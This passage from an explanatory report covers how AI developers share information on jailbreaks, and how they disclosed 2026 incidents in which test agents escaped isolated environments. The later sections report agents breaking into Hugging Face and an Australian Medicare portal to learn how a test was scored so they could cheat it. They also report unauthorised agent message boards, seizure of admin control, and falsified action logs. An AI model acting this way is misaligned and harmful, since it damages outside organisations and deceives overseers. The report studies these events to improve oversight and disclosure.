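Controlled access would let vetted researchers see the questions, detailed methods and possibly some transcripts. They could find a faulty answer key or a badly designed experiment, which the public can't do from a score alone. The Forum's middle tier includes government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and "key vendors", but the brief doesn't say who would decide which researchers to trust. A company that chose its own researchers could leave out its critics. The brief also doesn't mention DNA-synthesis companies, unless they count as vendors, although they are among the few recipients who could use a detailed description of a threat to stop it.

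The Forum also suggests that a company could share a specific weakness in a model more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This makes sense for a jailbreak that no longer works, but it would be riskier for a transcript containing biological instructions, which would work just as well a year later.

Attestation gives the public an independent opinion without revealing the hazardous material. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately from the company, and plans to do this again when it would help transparency. But it needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its review of the August risk report. An attestation is much less useful if the company can block it, because readers may never hear of an unfavourable one.

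Few people can do this work. Two of STREAM's eight authors work at SecureBio, and Luca Righetti was a senior author of both STREAM and the laboratory trial. Several opinions that appear independent may therefore come from the same few people, though this doesn't make them wrong. Government institutes could bring in more people, but not all institutes publish their findings.

Even a trustworthy attestation would not help every recipient. A company that makes synthetic DNA could learn from it that Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 was sound, but not which orders to check more closely. For that, the company would need a private warning describing the step at which the model helps, and neither STREAM nor the Forum's tiers require anyone to send one.

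## Exchange between competing developers: the Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers can still privately share with each other details that are too dangerous for a public test report. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to tell the others about weaknesses in frontier models, attempts to attack those models, and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use the agreement. It covers ongoing exchange, and the Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that the agreement has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

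### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement limits exchanges to three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief. The examples below illustrate what each could include.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | A prompt that gets past the safeguards |
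| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Internet addresses used by a group trying to steal weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon |

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. They can check their own systems for a reported weakness, improve their safeguards and monitoring, design new tests, do safety research, or prepare for a particular kind of incident. They can also generate artificial training data from it, but only to close a known safety gap. A company that received a set of dangerous biology questions could therefore train its model to refuse them, but could not use them to make the model better at biology.

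The restriction on permitted uses suits information about jailbreaks better than information about capabilities. A list of prompts that defeat a filter is of little use for building a better product. But a report on a rival's unreleased model also reveals how far ahead the rival is, which Shevlane and colleagues feared would speed up a race, and a company could respond by working faster without breaking the restriction.

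Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would have fitted the third category. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had access to the model as partners in Project Glasswing, but OpenAI and Meta were not among the partners Anthropic named. The Forum's brief came out five weeks after Anthropic's announcement and does not say whether those two companies were warned early.

### How a jailbreak might reach rival companies

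The Forum has not published its procedure, but the categories and permitted uses suggest roughly how a case would go. Suppose testers at one company find a way to make its model answer questions about nerve agents, and suspect that the same method works on other models.

1. The company confirms that the method works on many requests and starts to repair its own filters.
2. Its staff write a notice containing the prompts and the kinds of request they unlock. They leave out the model's design, its customers and the company's release plans.
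3. The notice goes through the Forum's secure channel to the teams that build safeguards at the other five companies.
4. Those teams try the prompts on their own models. If the prompts work, the teams train their filters to catch them and search their records for anyone who has already used them.
5. Once the fixes are in place, the first company publishes the finding, perhaps without the working prompts.

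Telling the public last makes sense because anyone with a subscription could use the prompts, and ordinary users could do nothing to block them. One weakness is that the Forum has not announced a deadline for passing on a jailbreak or repairing one, whereas security researchers who find a software flaw usually work to a 90-day deadline. A company might fix its own model before telling the others, which would leave their models exposed for longer.

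The nearest documented case came before the agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the Forum had tried out briefings based on its members' publications, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on malicious use. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, but did not specify whether they heard before the public. If they heard afterwards, the briefings saved them some reading but gave them no extra time to respond.

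### Keeping within antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Private contact between rivals is risky even when they don't intend to limit competition, because companies that know each other's prices or release dates can coordinate without an explicit agreement. Sharing a jailbreak reveals no such information, but a report about an unreleased model's abilities gives some indication of what the company will soon sell.

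The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The narrow categories exclude most business information, and the list of permitted uses gives every exchange a stated safety purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) adds that the group's legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law.

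The published descriptions mention no joint decisions, so each company apparently chooses its own response. This probably matters legally, because six rivals that agreed to postpone their next models would be restricting what customers can buy, even if they had an excellent safety reason. They would still be competing normally if each repaired a jailbreak on its own. The agreement therefore lets companies warn each other but gives them no obvious way to organise a collective delay.

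More than a year after the signing, the companies were still unsure how much the law allowed. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so they would matter more if the Forum admitted companies from other countries.

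Outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement handles these problems because its full text is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that they also cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The comment argues that private channels could still help, since a company's lawyers and press officers may let rivals see safety research that they would not want the public to read. Publishing the agreement would not expose any of that research, and it would let outsiders check that the rules keep prices and product plans out of the exchange.

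### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, the training of a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and sometimes let customers do so too. They object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects answers on a large scale in breach of their terms of service.

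In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

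The story compares this with cybersecurity, where companies regularly exchange data about attackers and their methods. One developer might warn the others that a network of accounts is sending huge numbers of similar questions, so that the other developers can look for the same pattern. Distillation fits the "threats" category only loosely, because someone who copies a model through paid accounts has ordinary access and uses it in a forbidden way. The Forum doesn't give distillation as an example in either of its 2026 descriptions of the agreement.

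Distillation gives developers a safety reason to cooperate. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student model's weights, criminals can use those abilities without any filter. He said that foreign rivals could also use distillation to speed up their AI development, and that hackers working for their governments could use the results against the United States.

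The companies also have money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one anonymous source in the Bloomberg story. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Rivals would have reason to cooperate against distillation even if the copied models were harmless. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that they would share a jailbreak as readily, because doing so mainly protects a competitor's customers.

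Distillation is also the hardest case under antitrust law, because the companies doing the copying are cheaper competitors. If three large developers exchanged lists of suspicious accounts and all closed them, an excluded customer could call it a boycott. The developers could answer that each had enforced its own terms. Meserole said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the companies' lawyers were not fully confident of that answer.

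### A year of results that outsiders cannot check

The Forum claims that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". According to its February 2026 progress update, companies exchanged material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

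The Forum gives no evidence that would let outsiders check the claim. It does not name any jailbreak that one company passed on and another then blocked, or say how many warnings were shared, how long they took to arrive or how many models they affected. The Future of Life Institute concluded in late 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear". The Forum has since described the permitted uses, but its reports on results are no more specific.

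Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a jailbreak that still works on one model shouldn't appear in a progress report. But yearly totals would hardly help an attacker. The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks its members shared, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and how many of the companies that found they were affected fixed the problem within a month. It could combine the figures so that readers couldn't tell which company had the most weaknesses.

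### What companies promise in writing

Each member also has its own safety framework, in which it can promise to share information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on whether they specify what the company will share with governments and other companies.

| Forum members | Score | Other companies | Score |
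|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | G42 | 90% |
| Amazon | 75% | Nvidia | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Cohere | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | xAI | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% | Naver | 10% |
| OpenAI | 10% | Magic | 0% |

The Forum's members average 43% and non-members 33%, a small difference given that the members have all signed an agreement to share information. Anthropic promised to tell a US government body when a model needed more than its basic protections, and to share worrying chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities with bodies such as the Forum. Amazon described exchanging threat patterns and countermeasures through the Forum. OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what it would share.

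These scores measure what companies promise to share, and a company may share much more than it promises, or less. Microsoft scored 10% here, but elsewhere in the same evaluation it gets credit for apparently giving the Forum substantial detail about its safeguards. G42, an Emirati company, matched Anthropic's score by promising threat intelligence to industry partners and more detailed information to its government. The researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

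Companies can also change their promises. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but by August it had changed the wording to "may notify", which lowered its score. Anthropic's score of 90% appears to be based on the policy it replaced in February 2026. Doing better on this criterion would barely raise a company's rating, because it accounts for only about 0.4% of the overall score.

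The Future of Life Institute looked for promises to share information and for public evidence of sharing. It found that Anthropic had committed to notify the government about dangerous models and that Google DeepMind had made a weaker commitment, but it found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta. It found no public sign that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which is also outside the Forum, told the institute that it had round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks such as biology and hacking.

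### Companies and governments outside the agreement

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. It also intended to build secure channels to governments and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. According to a May brief, it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. The Forum's standing page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no later update and names no new company or government as a participant, so the expansion remained a plan as far as the Forum's public record shows.

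xAI would be an obvious company to add. It already has a testing agreement with CAISI, so American officials may learn of a weakness in its model that its competitors never hear about. Chinese developers would be much harder to include. Their users could benefit from warnings about jailbreaks, but the current members accuse some of these companies of copying their models and would not want to show them how they detect it. A warning would also do less for models that people have already downloaded.

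Adding governments would also help, because an official with access to the Forum's channel could see when the same weakness affected several models at once. CAISI hears from each company separately. Meserole told Congress that policymakers had paid relatively little attention to how quickly AI's hacking skills were improving, and that the abilities of models like Mythos Preview were in line with existing trends. By then, the companies had been able to discuss such trends under their agreement for more than a year. He wanted officials to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify when information that companies volunteer to an agency could become public.

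Three of the Forum's members are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA, however, answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A standards body could require its members to pass on a serious jailbreak within a fixed number of days and penalise those that didn't,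 but companies that stayed out would have no such duty.

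## When test agents broke into real systems: who was told, and when

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets developers warn each other about attacks on their models. Its published terms do not cover warnings to outside organisations that those models have attacked. Several developers had to give such warnings in 2026, because AI agents they were testing or training escaped supposedly isolated environments and entered other people's systems. Often only the developer could explain the intrusion, and it had to decide whom to tell before it fully understood what had happened.

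### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test began reaching the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in an attempt to pass the test.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and went public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it did not know which model was responsible and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected. It had already told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

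For its own investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted-access programme for defenders.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate the test agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response, and that the name of an OpenAI machine appeared in its evidence. OpenAI confirmed its likely involvement to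 Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

In the first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described the findings as preliminary, and it added to them on 28 and 29 July. It first called one of the models a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also revealed that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners. In its August report, OpenAI still called one of these companies "Organization 1". Leaving out the name may have protected the company from embarrassment or further attacks, and other developers could learn from the incident without it.

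### The warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but some of its staff had seen signs of trouble eight weeks earlier. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared service inside OpenAI, which grew into an unauthorised message board. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

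On 27 June an alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Information about the agents had failed to pass between teams within the company well before anyone had to decide what to tell outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act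 on.

OpenAI did pass on one piece of information quickly. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the shared service's software, about a flaw the agents had used. Security teams already had a customary way to report software flaws, but OpenAI had no comparably clear procedure for agents that cooperated without permission.

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, accused OpenAI of knowing about rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that he gave the company until 1 October to produce documents. OpenAI's timeline supports the accusation against the company as a whole, because the staff on call in June knew what the agents were doing and let the test run. The timeline does not show that any one person had all the information and chose to ignore it.

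### What the outside investigators could examine

Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Both came out 44 days after the attack ended, much faster than METR's November review of Anthropic's research.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report spending six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and speaking at some length with nine researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, along with the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

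The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could be used to study how the attack worked, but they were a poor basis for estimating how many agents had used the board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced a sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were incomplete, so the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

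Their analysis added to the public account that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

In July OpenAI had said that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. A company that relied on OpenAI's account might have concluded that hiding the solutions would prevent another attack.

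Finally, the investigators found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small and easy to spot. This matters for future investigations because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did. The investigators saw no successful larger-scale tampering, but could not rule it out.

Their work had considerable limits. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledged that it sometimes made mistakes and might have misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning,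 compared with more than 100 in their private version.

OpenAI also chose the study's questions and the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The study did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of when its staff noticed the earlier signs and whom they told.

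Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This worry influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An air-accident board does not have this problem, because an airline cannot refuse an investigation. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models and examine their training data, both of which OpenAI's terms ruled out.

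### The Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching the records of billions of earlier agent runs for similar behaviour. It found that on 18 June an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

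OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. In between, on 26 August, OpenAI published its long account of the lessons from Hugging Face.

The email was useful once someone read it. OpenAI explained how the agent had got in and what the agent had read. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency and provide evidence. But it called the problem a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox where members of the public can report weaknesses.

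Events then moved slowly in Canberra as well:

- 11 September: cybersecurity staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident's impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
- 17 September: they briefed advisers to the minister responsible for the agency.
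- 19 September: the Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.

The first people to receive the report could close the portal, which was the most urgent job. They were less able to recognise that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, which had not happened in Australia before. The AI Safety Institute could have helped with that, but nobody contacted it for nine days. A ministerial representative then suggested informing it early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

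Officials also wanted some control over the news. On 18 September one of the minister's staff saw reports that OpenAI would soon start publishing incidents within days, and asked whether this one would be included. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. Australians learned of the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. He had told Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

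OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, including the Medicare portal. On 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that it had delayed telling those affected because it wanted more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information" and to make sure that several parts of a government are told. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

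### How long everyone waited

Other developers also had incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and in September Google confirmed events from May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

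OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

A question mark in the table means that the date is unknown or unconfirmed. All the dates are in 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication | Event to publication |
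|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, ? | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September, by the Prime Minister | 97 days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | ? | ? | ? | Early September, by Reuters | At least two months |
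| Anthropic | From April | ? | ? | ? | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta | ? | ? | ? | ? | 5 August | Months |
| Google | May | ? | ? | ? | September | Three to five months |

Only the first two cases have enough dates to show how long each step took. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause of the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began, and told Hugging Face the same day. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the notice 83 days after the break-in. It took about 55 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to send the email.

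Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and published an account of it, so it would have kept looking for the culprit whatever OpenAI did. Services Australia had noticed nothing and so depended most on a warning from OpenAI, but OpenAI was slowest to warn it. OpenAI may have acted faster in the Hugging Face case partly because it was more urgent, as the attack had just happened and had compromised live systems, while OpenAI discovered the Services Australia case in a mass of old records.

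### Why the existing rules did not fit

Product safety rules usually start from a released product that has harmed someone. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. It had no customers to complain, and OpenAI had no reason to publish a system card because it didn't plan to release the model. A report on internal use might have revealed that the model existed, but Hugging Face would not have learned about the break-in from it.

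Data-breach rules generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but it cannot report one it has not noticed. Hugging Face could tell its users and the police what it had lost, but not which company's test had caused the loss.

The custom for disclosing software flaws fitted a little better, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia followed it in form. But that custom is meant for outsiders who find a weakness and don't exploit it, and OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness to read private files. OpenAI's email, sent to the inbox for tip-offs, told the agency what to repair but gave officials little reason to treat it as news of an intrusion.

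The German wiki was even harder to classify. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI said it stayed silent because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The takeover may have done little damage to the wiki, but it showed that agents could find a place outside the company to communicate. Other developers needed to know that, whether or not the episode counted as a breach.

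Testing also makes an attack harder to recognise. Staff expect a model to try to hack something during a test of hacking skill, and they switch off the usual safeguards so that it can. The activity behind the alert of 27 June may have seemed less alarming because responders had traced it to such a test.

### Warning early or investigating first

A company has reasons to investigate before it notifies anyone. Early accounts contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first notice did about the agents' motive. A company that reviews billions of runs will also find an enormous number of visits to other people's websites. OpenAI says most of what it has reviewed was routine research, such as reading public pages to answer a question. If it had written to the owner of every site, the few serious warnings would have been easy to miss.

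ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) describes a narrower standard that OpenAI was using by late September. OpenAI contacted organisations if an agent might have got around their security controls, made a website unavailable or otherwise harmed them. This test is sensible because OpenAI can often apply it using its own records, before it knows everything the agent read.

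The argument for speed is strongest while a flaw is still open. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in, and OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 34 of them. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. A two-sentence notice in August would have been enough for Services Australia to take the portal offline, even without the agent's motive or the full list of files.

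An early warning can also improve the investigation. OpenAI could see what its agents had done and Hugging Face could see what had happened on its servers, and comparing credentials quickly linked the two. Services Australia had to search its logs in September for activity from June. Organisations often delete old logs, so the evidence a developer is waiting for may be deleted if it waits too long to warn them.

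Many objections to early notice apply mainly to early publication. If OpenAI had described the portal's flaw publicly on 12 August, attackers could have used it before the agency reacted. A private message carries much less risk, and the developer can correct it later. Even a public notice can be early and incomplete if the company has already closed the hole, as Hugging Face had by 16 July. Hugging Face stated what it did not know, and OpenAI contacted it the next day.

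One weakness of private notice is that the developer and the victim may both prefer to keep the incident quiet. Canberra's wish for a veto over publication was understandable while its staff were still checking the damage. But if a veto had kept the incident secret, other governments would not have known to check their own systems for activity by OpenAI's agents. A fixed publication date, with extensions while a flaw remains open, would limit how long the developer and the victim could withhold the information.

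### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It cut back the test environments' internet connections. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this was a retrospective test on an incident the company had used to improve the monitor, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a future incident.

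Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, before this rule, the test kept running after responders had seen the agents' message board. OpenAI is also writing rules on who can stop a test, who can restart it, and who coordinates notices to affected outsiders.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on earlier behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. OpenAI will publish some reports before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

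OpenAI's new targets are much faster than its earlier practice. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had found one of the six cases 38 days before publication, another 69 days before and several 114 days before. But complex cases, including those that may require notice to outsiders, have no fixed deadline, and a break-in like the one at Medicare would probably be one of these. The framework sets its fastest publication targets for the simplest cases, and the published targets include no deadline for notifying victims.

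In its continuing wider review, OpenAI had told dozens of organisations by 25 September that their systems might have been affected, and more than 100 by the hearing on 6 October. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records. It reported 53 cases in which agents had sent people's uploaded images to outside services. The company has been working on a way to report safety and security incidents to the US government, and hopes to develop common disclosure criteria with other developers and regulators.

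Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for similar intrusions into the country's government systems and found none. It said it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected an agent misbehaving. This is a clearer commitment than OpenAI's slow track, though a statement at a hearing is not binding.

Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. By late November the Australian government had set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare emails suggest that a reporting deadline in that law would be of limited use unless the law named an office to receive the reports, with staff on duty who could tell a report of an intrusion from an ordinary tip-off.

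## Incident deadlines in European and American law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal in 2026, the European Union and California already had deadlines for reporting AI incidents. New York and Illinois will add their own on 1 January 2027. These rules set different deadlines and differ on whether a company must report an incident that has not yet injured anyone.

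### What the AI Office learns about each model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This requirement is separate from Article 73, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses (European Commission, 2025). The deadlines for general-purpose models are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof.

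Signatories must also give the AI Office information before any incident occurs, in a Model Report due by the time they put a model on the market. The report contains every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks and explains how testers ran and scored the tests, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and how well people did on the same tasks. It also describes the safeguards and their limits, the protection against theft, and the company's plans for the model's development over the next six months.

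The company has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps the company from showing only reassuring answers, but five samples will often miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 50, five samples would include an example only about one time in ten. The company must also add any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the office can ask for more samples.

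The company can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must then send an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The interim version can leave out the detailed test results, so officials might not see them until three weeks after customers got the model.

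A company must update the report if an incident, a near miss or a change to the model seriously undermines the report's reasoning. It must send the finished update to the office within five business days. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities have not changed or the company is about to release a better one.

The AI Office gets some earlier warning from each company's safety framework, which the company must finalise at least two weeks before releasing a model. In it, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. This resembles the advance notice that Pistillo and Stix wanted, although a forecast is much less informative than a test result.

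The public gets less information, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report summary describes the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its protections. The company need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

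### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.
- 10 days for a person's death.
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

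The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company counts as aware once it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm, even without proof. Because a company that never looked for incidents would rarely learn of any, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other businesses how to report problems.

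A company has ten days to report a death, twice as long as it has to report a stolen file. A likely reason is that a break-in or an infrastructure failure may still be spreading when the report arrives, so officials can limit the damage. They cannot reverse a death, and it may take time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to it. But a model that has contributed to one death could contribute to another before the report is due.

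The two-day rule applies only if the disruption is irreversible. If an attack shut down a power station for a day and engineers then restored it, the company could argue that the five-day deadline applied instead. A company also might not know within two days whether the damage was permanent.

The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also includes the company's response so far and its recommendations for the authorities. The recommendations are particularly useful because an official may know that something serious has happened but not how to respond.

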